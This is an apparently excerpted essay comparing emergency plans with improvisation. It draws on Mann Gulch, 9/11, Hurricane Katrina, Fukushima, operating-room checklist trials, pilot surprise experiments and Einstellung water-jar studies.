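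Then Dodge ordered them to drop their tools. In Weick's account, firefighters without tools no longer knew who they were, so each man looked after himself instead of acting as part of a crew. By the time Dodge lit his fire, his order seemed crazy to them. Weick calls this kind of breakdown a "cosmology episode", in which people lose both their sense of what is happening and the means to rebuild it.

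Basbøll (2015) checked this account against Maclean's book in *Error and Blame, part 1*. Maclean wrote that young smokejumpers called every fire they jumped on a ten o'clock fire, so the phrase expressed an attitude or a target, not a misjudgment of this fire. Maclean also wrote that the men had given up hope of finishing by morning before they headed for the river. Basbøll could find no passage in which they ignored clues, and says that the terrain hid the fire at the decisive moment. He objects most strongly that Weick blamed Dodge's leadership for the deaths when Maclean had warned against that kind of story. Foss (2010), in *Pomo Periscope XX*, quotes a broader charge from one of Basbøll's journal articles, that Weick's work contains "significant instances of plagiarism and misreading".

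Judging by the passages he cites, Basbøll is right about what the men expected. Later in the same article, Weick himself writes that the crew believed all fires were ten o'clock fires, which is closer to Maclean's account. But men who had given up on finishing by morning did not necessarily expect to run for their lives. Rothermel reports that neither surviving crew member recalled worrying about safety before the turn, and he suspects that even afterward the men did not realize how serious their position was. So they underestimated the danger, but there is little evidence that they stubbornly explained away warnings.

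Dekker writes that the men who died at Mann Gulch were the ones who kept to the rule about carrying their tools everywhere. Rothermel's account contradicts this, since the official report placed all the tools within a 100-foot circle. Weick argued in 1993 that dropping the tools destroyed the crew's identity, but when he compared Mann Gulch with a later fire, he emphasized that people who keep their tools run more slowly.

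When the crew dropped their tools may have mattered more than their identity as firefighters. One estimate from the later fire is that people move 15 to 20 percent faster without packs and tools. At that rate, Dodge's crew would have gained a little over a minute by dropping everything when they turned around. The top of the slope was only 100 to 140 yards above where Dodge lit his fire, so a minute might have saved some of them. It's hard to blame Dodge for the delay, because he could not know how fast the fire would move in the grass.

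The crew's refusal is also less mysterious than Weick's account suggests. In the half-minute between the escape fire and the main fire, the men had to understand an idea they had never heard of, over the noise of the fire, from a foreman most of them barely knew. Perrow's dilemma fits this moment because the crew needed both a new idea and instant obedience to it, and no training had prepared them for that combination.

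### Four sources of resilience

In the second part of *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations*, Weick proposes four things that could keep a group from falling apart like this. The first is skill in improvisation and bricolage (making something useful from whatever is at hand). The second is a "virtual role system", in which each member can picture everyone's job and take over one that falls vacant. The third is an "attitude of wisdom", which treats past experience as useful but incomplete. The fourth is respectful interaction, in which people trust others' reports, report honestly themselves and still take their own observations seriously.

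Dodge's escape fire is good evidence for improvisation, though it also favors planning. People under pressure usually fall back on habit, but Dodge invented something. Weick points out that the Forest Service had four guidelines for emergencies: start a backfire, get to a ridge where there is less fuel, turn into the fire and work through it, and choose the spot where the fire will reach you. The escape fire loosely fits all four. If Dodge had the guidelines in mind, he was recombining parts of an official procedure, and a more detailed instruction might have helped him less.

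The evidence for respectful interaction is mixed. Weick notes that Sallee and Rumsey stuck together and lived. Rumsey collapsed beyond the ridge, and Sallee roused him, so having a partner may well have saved his life. But Rothermel mentions a third man who climbed with them to the base of the rock wall, did not go through the crevice and died. The crevice was at least as important as having a partner. One accident with three survivors cannot separate these causes, and it provides almost no evidence on whether the other two proposals would have worked.

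Later firefighters did not have to improvise as Dodge had, because the Forest Service adopted the escape fire as a tactic and lying down while a fire passes over became a drill with its own equipment. On August 29, 1985, the Butte fire in Idaho trapped 73 people. They moved into clearings larger than football fields, which crews had prepared in advance, and lay under reflective shelters for one to two hours while the forest burned around them. Nobody ran and nobody died, though five went to the hospital. Investigators estimated that at least 60 would have been killed without the clearings and shelters. Rothermel cautions that these crews belonged to a large organization that had been at the fire for some time, while Dodge's had only just arrived.

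### Two ways to fail with a procedure

Dekker describes the choice that crews like Dodge's face. They can keep to a procedure that no longer fits, or depart from it without knowing enough about the situation or the likely result. If things go badly, others will blame them for inflexibility in the first case and for breaking the rules in the second.

Dekker contrasts two views of procedures. In the first, a procedure is the safest known way to do a job, so safety comes from following it. A study for an aircraft manufacturer seemed to support this view because it listed pilots' departures from basic procedure as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. Dekker replies that flights that end safely may contain just as many departures, so counting them only in accidents proves little. In the second view, which he prefers, a procedure is a resource that people need skill to apply. Aircraft mechanics,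 for example, often lack the right tools or enough time, so they adapt to get planes back into service.

Dekker's main example of a failure to adapt is Swissair Flight 111, which crashed near Halifax in 1998, killing all 229 people on board. After the pilots reported smoke, the copilot favored a rapid descent and suggested dumping fuel early. The captain told him not to descend too fast and kept to the checklists while the fire spread. The example is weaker than it looks, partly because Dekker relied on a 1999 newspaper article. Adapting sooner would have been reasonable, but Canada's Transportation Safety Board later concluded that the crew could not have landed in time from any point after they first smelled the fire.

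The South Canyon fire in Colorado, which killed 14 firefighters on July 6, 1994, is closer to the second failure. The crews cut a fireline downhill toward the fire, knowing this was dangerous, and nobody had told one of the crews how the local oak burns when it is dry. Quentin Rhoades, a smokejumper, thought about looking at the printed list of standing orders and warning signs he was carrying, but didn't because "we were violating too many to contemplate". The list could have served as a set of assumption checks. Weick explains that people who have publicly committed themselves to a risky action look for reasons to think it safe. If he is right, a check will work only if somebody has to act on it.

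Telling people to follow the rules more strictly would probably have helped at South Canyon, but Dekker argues that in other situations such pressure makes people wait for more evidence before they adapt, which can be fatal in a fast crisis. Allowing more freedom produces more failed adaptations. He recommends training people to judge when to adapt, but admits researchers did not know how best to do this. One promising idea came from airline researcher Örjan Goteman, who noticed that busy pilots drop some tasks before others. An airline could decide in advance which tasks pilots should drop first and train them to do so.

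Following the plan and adapting conflict mainly when one person must choose between two actions at the same moment. A pilot cannot finish every checklist and also land immediately, and Dodge's men could not both run and lie down. Over a whole response, the two more often complement each other. The fire department kept its roles fixed so that it could change tactics, and the trauma staff could argue over an unusual patient because the routine ones needed so little discussion.

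The parts that stayed fixed in these cases were mostly what Dynes and his colleagues would call answers to common demands, such as who is in command and how crews report. Some firefighters at South Canyon did not know who the commander was, which suggests how badly things can go without such answers.

These organizations' skill at adapting is harder to copy than their structure, because it takes frequent practice. Trauma staff can learn from many patients a week and carrier crews from many landings a day, whereas most emergency planners seldom meet the crisis they plan for. Long experience can also be dangerous. Weick cites evidence that firefighters are most at risk in their first two years and again after 10 to 15 years, when they may think they have seen everything.

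After South Canyon, Weick proposed a briefing that needs very little practice. Leaders would say what they think the crew faces, what it should do and why, and what it should watch for, then ask for replies. Dodge gave no such reasons when he sent his men toward the river. If he had explained that the plan depended on the fire staying on the other side of the gulch, they would all have known to watch for it to cross.

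## Case studies of improvisation in disasters

Many of the people who respond to a disaster have never worked together, unlike an aircraft carrier's crew. The Disaster Research Center has studied them since 1963 by sending researchers to the scene to observe and conduct interviews. By the mid-1990s, its archives held about 3,000 transcribed interviews and 5,000 to 6,000 untranscribed ones, according to Kreps, who had helped write the center's 1972 report on planning.

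### How often responders improvise

Kreps and his students used these archives to measure how far people departed from their usual roles. In *Disaster, Action, and Order*, Bosworth (1985) selected 38 cases from 423 instances of organizing in 15 disasters. She distinguished role-playing, in which people do what others already expect of someone in their position, from role-making, in which they work out the role as they go. In *Organizing, Role Enactment, and Disaster*, Kreps and Bosworth (1994) built a formal theory on how people come to hold roles and how those roles fit together.

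In *Organization and Role*, Mooney (1989), another of Kreps's students, refined the method and applied it to 29 organizations that formed during 12 natural disasters in the United States. She chose them from a set of 52 because they had the best records. For each, she asked whether people's disaster roles suited their ordinary occupations, whether people in different roles already had a working relationship, and how inventively they performed.

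On average, 66 percent of the roles suited the ordinary occupations of the people who filled them, and 19 percent did not. Relationships changed much more, with about 41 percent of the links between roles being new and 35 percent already existing. The remaining roles and links were evenly split or too poorly documented to classify. On a four-level scale of innovation, 59 percent of the performances that Mooney could classify were at the lowest level, 39 percent were at the second, and fewer than 3 percent were higher.

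So people mostly did familiar work with new partners. Because these organizations did not exist before the disaster, they probably improvised more than an ordinary police or fire department would. But Mooney points out that most American disasters cause limited social disruption, so a worse disaster might force people further from their usual work.

One of Mooney's cases is a crew of ten volunteers who removed fallen trees from houses after a tornado, using chain saws and a Civil Defense truck. They included a social psychologist, a clinical psychologist, a housepainter and an undergraduate. Nine of the ten were doing work unrelated to their ordinary occupations, and 38 of the 42 pairs that Mooney examined had no earlier connection. One man devised a way to lower dangerous debris with a boom and pulley, which worked and was adopted by the crew as a standard method. Even so, Mooney placed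 all ten men only at the second level of innovation, because clearing fallen trees was a job that already existed.

Webb (2004), in *Role improvising during crisis situations*, used the same archives to classify the changes responders make into five types: procedures, status, norms, equipment and location. The archives also cover technological crises and civil disturbances, so these types are not specific to natural disasters.

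*Cognitive Correlates of Improvised Behaviour in Disaster Response* (Mendonça, Webb and colleagues, 2014) analyzed police officers' reports on the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing and the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center. Conventional behavior was prominent and was associated with recognizing a situation, while improvised behavior was associated with more explicit reasoning. This fits the view that plans help by freeing people's attention for unexpected problems.

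### New York on September 11

People in the World Trade Center began the response themselves. They left the towers in an orderly way and with almost no panic, according to the SSRC's *Strength of a City*, which credits what tenants had learned from the 1993 bombing there. After that attack, the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which owned the buildings, had improved the emergency lighting, marked the stairs with luminous paint and held regular drills.

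One lesson from the 1993 World Trade Center bombing no longer applied in 2001. Helicopters had lifted some people from a roof in 1993, but in 2001 some of those trapped on the upper floors climbed toward the roof and found the doors locked. Improvisation probably led to deaths too. Minutes before the second plane struck, people in the South Tower heard an announcement that their building was safe and that they could return to their offices. The prepared script included the statement that the incident was in the other tower, but not the advice to go back. The advice was reasonable on the assumption that the first crash was an accident.

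Petrescu-Prahova and Butts (2008), in *Emergent Coordinators in the World Trade Center Disaster*, studied who organized the response in its first hours. They used transcripts of 15,830 transmissions on 17 Port Authority radio channels, nine used by police and security staff and eight by people such as electricians, elevator mechanics and train workers. They mapped who spoke to whom on each channel. They counted someone as a coordinator if that person ranked in roughly the top tenth both for the number of people they spoke to and for how often they linked others who were not in direct contact.

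About 87 percent of the coordinators had no formal coordinating role. People who had one, such as dispatchers, were nearly three times as likely as everyone else to become coordinators (25 percent against 8.5 percent), but they made up fewer than 5 percent of the people on the radio. Having a formal role predicted who became a coordinator about as well among mechanics as among police officers.

Much of the coordination was simple. On one channel, operations staff agreed to meet at a street corner, had to leave it, chose a new place and then had to tell colleagues who had missed the change. An agency could plan for this by letting anyone on the channel name a meeting point. The study can't show how unusual the pattern was, because Petrescu-Prahova and Butts had no recordings from an ordinary day. They also identified formal roles from words such as "desk" or "dispatch" in how people addressed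 each other, so they may have missed some supervisors.

*Creativity in Emergency Response to the World Trade Center Disaster*, by Kendra and Wachtendorf, describes several improvised operations. It draws on the work of Disaster Research Center researchers, who reached New York within two days of the disaster and spent more than 750 hours observing the response over the next two months.

The boat evacuation began without central direction. A manager at Circle Line, a sightseeing company whose six boats carried about 30,000 people, said, "We just started doing it." Coast Guard officers then boarded a harbor pilots' boat and assigned vessels as they arrived. Inspectors at the docks received permission to let captains exceed their boats' certified passenger limits. They had the experience to weigh the danger of overloading a boat against that of leaving people behind. Coast Guard officials estimated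 that about 500,000 people left Manhattan by water.

One Coast Guard officer called the evacuation "ad hoc", while another described it as an extension of the agency's plan for a catastrophic search and rescue, written for accidents such as the loss of a large ferry. By the second description, the harbor had a relevant plan, and the operation was adaptive rather than creative improvisation. The plan was written for a different cause and far fewer passengers, but it involved many of the same boats, officers and skills.

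Earlier preparation also helped officials replace the city's lost operations center. They moved between temporary sites with a mobile communications van before settling at the pier, where they installed everything from computers to carpet. Officials already knew that computer maps were useful because the old center had mapping equipment. At the pier, city specialists, local students and professors, and staff from a mapping company built a much larger mapping operation, with a service desk where responders could order a map. So many requests came in that the team had to design an online queue.

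Agencies that had attended the city's drills essentially re-created their working relationships each day. Other organizations had never taken part in any drills and relied on contacts from their ordinary business. The drills therefore explain only some of the coordination.

Improvisation by one group often caused problems for another. The collapse had destroyed the center's visitor badges, so officials first accepted any government identification, then printed paper badges that were easy to copy, and eventually issued plastic ones with photographs and access codes. Contractors' temporary badges had no names on them. One supervisor who had about 20 badges but needed more workers sent 20 people in, then had one of them collect the badges and bring in further groups of 19. He got his building repaired, but he bypassed a check meant to control who entered a dangerous site that was also a crime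 scene.

City departments also argued bitterly over how soon to start washing the trucks that carried hot debris and toxic dust from the site. The health department wanted washing equipment immediately, while the construction department wanted to design a heated facility that would still work in December. It eventually built one. Officials introduced new supply-tracking software during the response, and one logistics officer complained that this was a bad time to learn it. But when an airliner crashed in Queens that November, the staff already knew how to use it.

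### Hurricane Katrina

Researchers and officials had forecast the flood that followed Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and the evacuation plan worked fairly well for people with cars. Around a million people drove out of the region before the storm, but many of those without cars stayed. About 1,800 people died, according to Castor and Bartesaghi (2016). Other American cities had also responded badly to threats they had foreseen. The SSRC essay on New York cites the Los Angeles riots and Hurricane Andrew, both in 1992, and the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle.

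The SSRC essay on Katrina traces many of the failures to inflexibility. By some accounts, federal officials overestimated how much the city could do for itself, while local officials assumed that federal help would come quickly. These assumptions help explain why FEMA waited for local requests instead of acting first.

The Coast Guard faced the same storm and lost its own staging station in Gulfport, Mississippi, yet its rescues were among the most praised parts of the response. Its commanders could act fairly independently, its crews were trained for a range of tasks, and it was used to working with civilians, many of whom brought their own boats. This comparison is fairer than one between New York and New Orleans because both agencies responded to the same flood.

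The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of independence, because the Coast Guard's task was easier to improvise. A helicopter crew can see a family on a roof, lift them off and know that the rescue has succeeded. Evacuating a city by bus requires drivers, fuel, passable roads and somewhere to take people, and no single crew can supply them all.

When the city improvised a shelter, responders completed only the first step. As conditions worsened at the Superdome, the planned refuge, officials directed people to the convention center, which nobody had stocked with food or water. Thousands of people gathered there. On September 1, three days after the storm, the head of FEMA said the federal government had learned of them only that day. Opening the building was sensible, but the people in charge of supplies had no reason to send any to a place outside the plan.

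The King's Fund's *Discipline and agility in a crisis* describes another improvised escape route. A local sheriff directed evacuees across the Crescent City bridge, but officers on the other side stopped them at gunpoint. The sheriff's authority over the evacuees did not extend to the far side of the bridge. In New York harbor, by contrast, the Coast Guard had a recognized role on the water, and no town on the New Jersey shore turned the boats away.

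### Fukushima Daiichi

At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, the staff had accident manuals but lost the means to use them. The manuals were written for operators who had working instruments and electricity for the valves. A 1990 government guideline allowed designers to disregard a long loss of alternating current because regulators expected engineers to restore it quickly.

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant off from the grid, and the three running reactors shut down automatically. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded most of the backup generators and many of the batteries. The fuel in the three reactors was still producing heat, and without cooling, it melted.

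| What the workers lacked | What they improvised | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments | Connected car batteries to the control panels | Some readings returned, but the water level for reactor 1 was falsely high |
| Cooling pumps | Used fire engines to pump in fresh water, then seawater | Water reached reactor 1 only after much of its fuel had melted, and some leaked into other pipes |
| Power to release pressure | Tried to open valves by hand in high radiation, then used a portable air compressor | Pressure in reactor 1 fell on the afternoon of March 12, about an hour before a hydrogen explosion |
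| Electricity | Laid a cable from a generator truck | The explosion damaged the cable soon after workers had connected it |

The workers were inventive and brave, but each remedy took hours, and the explosions undid some of their work. Their worst handicap was probably not knowing the state of the reactors. Reactor 1 had a cooling system that could run without pumps. Operators had been switching it on and off after the earthquake because their procedures limited how fast the reactor could cool, and it was off when the tsunami struck. With the panels dark, they could not tell whether it was running, and managers in the plant's emergency center believed for hours that it was. If the managers had known it was not, they would have had good reason to get water into reactor 1 sooner.

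Improvising also brought the plant manager, Masao Yoshida, into conflict with his superiors. On March 12, a senior company official at the prime minister's office told him to stop pumping seawater because the government had not yet approved it. Yoshida quietly told a colleague to ignore the order he was about to give, then loudly gave it during a video conference, and the pumping continued. Most people now think he was right, but his deception left his superiors with a false picture of the reactor, which would have been dangerous if he had been wrong.

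The fuel in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi melted, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. At Fukushima Daini, a sister plant a few miles south, the tsunami also knocked out most of the cooling, but one outside power line survived, so the operators could still read their instruments. Workers laid about nine kilometers of heavy cable by hand in roughly a day, and all four reactors reached a safe shutdown. The wave at Daini was smaller, so the comparison is not exact. Still, it suggests that planners who expect surprises should protect the instruments first, because people who improvise need to see whether their fixes are working.

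### Plans written to reassure

The sociologist Lee Clarke called plans like these "fantasy documents" in *Mission Improbable* (1999). As Kendra and Wachtendorf summarize his argument, organizations write plans partly to show the public that they are competent, and a plan can make an uncertain danger appear manageable. The planners may have little or no experience of the event they describe, so they have no sound basis for saying that their measures would work.

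Alyeska, the oil industry consortium that ran the terminal in Prince William Sound, Alaska, had a plan to clean up a spill of 200,000 barrels, although nobody had ever recovered most of a spill that large from open water. It promised to have equipment at the site within about five hours. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground and spilled roughly 260,000 barrels. Alyeska's response barge was out of service and not loaded, the equipment took more than 12 hours to arrive, and crews recovered only a small part of the oil. Twenty years later, BP's spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico included walruses in its list of local wildlife, although they live in the Arctic.

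The Alaskan planners forecast the spill quite well, describing one of nearly the right size in the right place. But they lacked evidence that they could do what they promised. A drill with the real barge, unlike a better forecast, would have exposed the problem.

McEntire and colleagues describe a related problem, the "paper plan syndrome", in which community leaders, when asked if they are ready, say they have a plan. They cite New Orleans as an example, but the label fits less well there because the city's planners had a realistic idea of the hurricane and knew that many residents had no cars. The plan's weakness was its provision for drivers and supplies.

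Defenders of planning reply that even a weak plan brings people together. The SSRC essay on Katrina makes this argument while accepting Clarke's criticism. By Mooney's figures, about two-fifths of the links in a new disaster organization connect people who have never dealt with each other, so each introduction made beforehand could save some time.

This defense depends on who attends the planning meetings. An agency that hires a consultant to write its plan makes few contacts, and Alyeska's plan gave little part in the response to fishing crews, who later helped with the cleanup. Weak plans can also satisfy the people who ought to object, a problem this defense leaves out. If regulators had seen no plan at all for Prince William Sound, they might have insisted on a working barge.

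### Choosing cases and imagining alternatives

These cases probably make improvisation look more effective than it usually is. Researchers tend to choose disasters with a lot of improvisation; Malešič, for example, lists the extent of improvisation among the main selection criteria. Kendra and Wachtendorf borrow a definition of creativity from business research that requires an idea to be both new and appropriate. That definition excludes new ideas that failed, so creativity can hardly look bad. The contractor's badge trick and the announcement in the South Tower were also new ideas.

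Good luck can also be mistaken for good judgment. The Coast Guard's decision to let boats exceed their limits is seen as a model of flexible authority because no overloaded ferry capsized. If one had capsized with several hundred people aboard, investigators would probably have asked why inspectors had ignored the safety certificates, although the decision would have been just as reasonable at the time.

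Case studies also can't show what would have happened if people had responded differently. Nobody knows how many more people would have left Manhattan, or how much sooner, if harbor crews had rehearsed an evacuation. Failures are hard to interpret for the same reason. The ice trucks that sat waiting after Katrina are evidence that drivers should have acted without instructions, but if a hundred drivers had each chosen a destination, some shelters might have received ten loads and others none.

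Comparing groups within one disaster, such as the Coast Guard with FEMA or Daini with Daiichi, reduces this problem because both groups faced much the same event. It can't remove the problem, because the groups still differed in their tasks, equipment and luck. To find out how much a plan helps when it doesn't fit the crisis, researchers need an experiment in which people with and without the plan face the same surprise.

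## Experiments on checklists, surprises and training

Most experiments on how much plans help come from hospitals and airlines, which already have realistic simulators and whose emergencies often last minutes instead of months. Each experiment addresses only part of the question. Some compare people with and without a plan when the plan fits the crisis, while others give everyone the plan and vary how the emergency appears.

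### Crisis checklists in the operating room

A crisis checklist is a pre-written response plan for a medical emergency. Cardiac arrest and massive bleeding are common across a large hospital, but any one surgeon or nurse may seldom see them. *Crisis checklists for the operating room* describes how researchers used published research, expert advice and simulations to write checklists for 12 of the most frequent operating-room crises. They also chose 46 measures of essential care. In a pilot test, two operating teams, with 11 people in total, failed to provide this care about one-sixth as often with the checklists as without them.

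In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists*, Arriaga, Bader and colleagues (2013) put 17 operating teams from three institutions through a total of 106 simulated crises. These included a severe allergic reaction, air in the bloodstream and a hemorrhage that set off a deadly heart rhythm, according to NEJM Clinician. Each team handled a randomly chosen half of its crises with a set of checklists and the other half from memory.

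Teams missed 23 percent of the lifesaving steps when working from memory and 6 percent when they had checklists. After adjusting for the institution, the type of crisis, and the effects of learning and fatigue, Arriaga and colleagues put the relative risk of missing a step at 0.28 (95 percent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.42), which means checklists prevented roughly seven in ten omissions. Every team did better with checklists. Because each team was compared with itself, differences in skill between teams can't explain the result.

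The outcome measure favors the checklists because the researchers counted essential steps, which are what a checklist lists. The trial couldn't measure whether more patients would have lived. The teams also knew they had come to manage crises, and the researchers had written checklists for the kinds of crisis they simulated. The trial is therefore strong evidence that a script helps in the kinds of crisis it was written for, but it doesn't test what happens when a crisis differs from the plan.

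Other simulations had similar results. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* cites two. In intensive care, checklists raised the number of key items that staff completed from 7 to 9, and on a surgical ward, a similar aid cut omissions of critical steps from 33 to 10 percent. More recently, *Augmented Reality in Enhancing Operating Room Crisis Checklist Adherence* compared checklists shown in a headset with paper ones and with none, so it tested the format of checklists rather than how well they fit the crisis.

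Results were less favorable in primary care. *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions*, a randomized trial that simulated emergencies in the participants' own clinics, found no significant benefit from checklists. Staff used an adrenaline auto-injector incorrectly in 76 percent of instances, and many teams struggled to ventilate the patient with a mask and bag. A checklist can remind a nurse to give adrenaline, but it is a poor way to learn how the injector works during an emergency. The researchers also note that earlier trials used volunteers in dedicated simulators. Their result suggests that the large gains in operating rooms depended partly on teams already having the skills, though it doesn't prove that checklists are useless in clinics.

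### Familiar emergencies that arrive unannounced

In 2009 the captain of Colgan Air Flight 3407 responded to a stall warning by pulling the nose up, although pilots routinely practice the correct response of pushing it down. The crash killed fifty people. Accidents like this led Steve Casner, a psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams to ask whether emergency training works outside the training session.

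Researchers tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator for a paper published in 2013. When emergencies appeared just as they do in training, all 18 pilots responded correctly. When the same emergencies appeared in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a news release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. Geven, one of the researchers, explained that pilots who know what is coming in a drill never have to practice recognizing it.

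Casner's team did not report checking that the pilots were surprised, so some of the errors may have come from harder circumstances rather than from surprise. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) ran a tighter comparison in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*. Twenty airline pilots each flew the same simulated stall twice, once after a warning and once without. To create the surprise, the researchers told the pilots that the session had moved on to sensory illusions and, just as the stall began, asked them to look away from their instruments and rate how sick they felt.

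When the pilots expected the stall, 16 of the 20 began by pushing the nose down, as the procedure requires. Only 6 did so when the stall surprised them. The researchers scored each pilot on four parts of the procedure, for a total of 80 in each condition. The pilots got 46 right when they expected the stall and 20 when they didn't. Surprise also roughly doubled their average response time, from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds.

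Even so, every pilot recovered, and none came close to a critical safety limit. They lost an average of 1,693 feet when surprised and 1,508 feet when warned. Landman and colleagues acknowledge that looking away probably accounts for some of the difference in these flight measurements. They also note that many pilots made mistakes even with a warning, so the short practice session had not made them proficient. They add that full proficiency might protect pilots from the effects of surprise.

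In both experiments the procedure still suited the emergency, but the pilots either failed to see that it applied or carried it out badly. One said afterward that he had a different "mental image" of the task and "had to switch". EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, describes the danger that startled pilots will drop well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind. Critics of plans often assume the opposite, that surprised people cling to the script.

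A written checklist may help because nobody has to remember its steps, but somebody still has to recognize which one to use. A surgical team usually has time to do that. A pilot in a stall may have only seconds, and must then rely on whatever training has made automatic.

### When a practiced method blocks a better one

Making a method automatic has a drawback, which the psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated in 1942 with water-measuring puzzles. Participants had to measure out a given amount using three unmarked jars of known sizes. For example, if the jars hold 22, 57 and 10 units and the goal is 15, the solution is to fill the second jar, then pour from it to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice (57 − 22 − 10 − 10 = 15). The next several problems work the same way.

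Then the problems change. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a goal of 20, the practiced method still works, but so does simply taking 3 from 23. With jars of 14, 39 and 8 and a goal of 6, the practiced method gives 9, and the only solution is 14 − 8. (These numbers are from *Mind the Trap*, a later study that adapted Luchins's problems.)

Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022) recounts that people who had practiced a long method tended to keep using it, while those without that practice saw a shorter one at once. When Luchins told participants "Don't be blind," more than half of them found the short method. The warning was a very simple remedy, but it came from an experimenter who knew that a shorter method existed.

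Luchins claimed that practice beyond the first problem made no difference. Crooks and McNeil (2009) tested this in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* by randomly assigning 81 American undergraduates to solve between 0 and 40 practice problems.

| Practice problems | Used the short method on both problems that allowed either method | Solved the problem that only the short method could solve |
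|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 7% | 43% |

One practice problem was enough to make most students miss the shortcut when the method they had practiced still worked. But when that method stopped working, every student who had done 5 or 10 practice problems abandoned it. A sizable share of students got stuck only after 20 or 40 practice problems.

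The students also learned from the outright failure. On two further problems that allowed either method, a larger share of every group than before used the short one both times. That share rose from zero to 60 percent in the group with 10 practice problems, but only from 7 to 29 percent in the group with 40.

This suggests that a plan that fails openly may be less dangerous than one that partly works, because responders can see from the failure that the plan's assumptions are wrong. The students found out within seconds that their answer was wrong, but responders to a slow crisis can't expect such quick feedback.

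The groups averaged only 13 or 14 students, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Boredom could explain part of the decline after 40 problems, though those students got 98 percent of their practice problems right and solved the last one faster than the other groups did. The task was also an arithmetic puzzle with nothing at stake, which is very different from an emergency.

People can't easily tell when a familiar method is influencing them. In water-jar experiments where participants thought aloud, they kept starting with the wrong jar even while looking for an alternative, according to *Using position rather than color at the traffic light*. Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet found much the same in 2008 when they tracked the eyes of chess players. Players who had spotted a familiar winning sequence said they were searching for a shorter one, but kept looking at the squares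 that mattered for the familiar one. In related work, the same researchers found that the very best players were less susceptible, which is a reason not to blame expertise itself.

A recent replication supports that caution. The water-level task asks people to judge where the water's surface lies in a tilted container. Hecht and Proffitt reported in 1995 that people who handled liquids at work did worse than others, but Vasta and colleagues reported the reverse two years later. In 2026, *A Replication Examining Occupational Experience and Performance on the Water-Level Task* repeated the comparison with 407 adults in Germany and could not reproduce the 1995 result. The replication doesn't undermine the water-jar findings, because it concerns years of ordinary experience rather than drilling in a single method. It does show that the evidence for the appealing idea that experience impairs judgment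 can be weak.

### Varied practice

If drilling one version of an emergency makes people slow to recognize others, varying the drill might help. Landman and colleagues suggested this in 2017 and published a test of it with 20 airline pilots in 2018.

All the pilots flew 14 short practice runs, about half an hour in total, in a simulator of a light twin-engine propeller plane. They practiced handling engine and rudder failures. Ten pilots knew in advance what would fail and repeated each failure several times in a row. For the other ten, the researchers alternated the failures, changed the wind and the timing, and at the start of each pair of runs said only that something would go wrong. These pilots took longer to identify the failures during practice, so an instructor might have thought their training was going worse.

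The main test combined the two problems in a new way. During takeoff the right engine gradually lost more than half its thrust, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Neither group had practiced landing in this condition. At low speed, uneven thrust rolls the plane faster than the pilot can correct, so the pilot has to land fast or use very little power.

Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, as did two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable-practice group lost control in the air, and some in that group made things worse by adding power. The researchers' statistical test gives a probability of 0.002 that a difference this large would arise by chance. An exact test, which is better suited to such small groups, gives about 0.005. The size of the benefit is much less certain than its existence. The gap was 70 percentage points,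 with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 27 to 86.

The researchers had moved three pilots into the predictable group to balance experience between the groups, so the assignment was not fully random. All three were instructors or had extra experience with similar planes, which should have helped that group.

In a second surprise, the speed indicator began to drift from the true speed after takeoff. Neither group had practiced this failure, and it had nothing to do with uneven thrust. The pilots with varied practice identified it in 118 seconds on average and the others in 136, a difference small enough to be chance. So the varied group had probably learned how a plane behaves with uneven thrust, rather than how to handle surprises in general. But with ten pilots in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest general benefit.

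In terms of the worm model, varied practice seems to raise the chance p that a prepared response will work, by making that response work against similar threats too. It may also shorten the false start, because pilots who understand the aircraft can see sooner that something else is wrong. There is no evidence here that varied practice prepares anyone for an entirely different kind of threat.

Departing from the standard drill can also backfire. In a later experiment with 40 airline pilots, one group practiced stalls by causing the stall themselves and flying past the alarms. The other group started from a paused simulation and had to recover as soon as it resumed. When a stall later came as a surprise, the pilots who had practiced flying past the alarms pushed the nose down less firmly and felt more pressed for time than the other group. A crisis exercise could have a similar effect if participants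 always discuss an alarm for an hour before anyone acts on it.

None of these pilots took the test weeks or months after training. Half an hour in a simulator can't show whether skills from varied practice fade faster or slower than skills from repetition. Airlines need skills that last until the next training session, and a national agency may need them to last for years.

### Experiments on improvisation and security playbooks

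Improvisation is harder to test than checklist use because there is no list of correct steps to count. David Mendonça's analysis of police reports from Oklahoma City and New York linked improvised behavior to explicit reasoning, and he has also studied improvisation with simulations. With Giampiero Beroggi, William Wallace and others, he developed exercises in which groups of emergency personnel responded to simulated accidents at the Port of Rotterdam for which the planned response was not enough.

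The purpose was mainly to learn how software could support groups that have to improvise. The work is useful for designing tools, but it doesn't show whether people who know a plan well improvise better than people who have none. To find out, researchers would need problems with several acceptable answers, and judges who rate the responses without knowing who had the plan.

Computer security would suit such an experiment because companies already use playbooks for incidents such as ransomware, in which attackers lock an organization's files and demand payment. *How Ready is Your Ready?* (2022), by Rock Stevens and colleagues, examined the usability of playbook frameworks, and *Do You Play It by the Books?* (2024), by Daniel Schlette and colleagues, studied playbooks and what influences them. This research is mostly about how organizations write, understand and adapt playbooks. It doesn't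 compare how well responders do with and without a playbook when an attack differs from the one the playbook covers.

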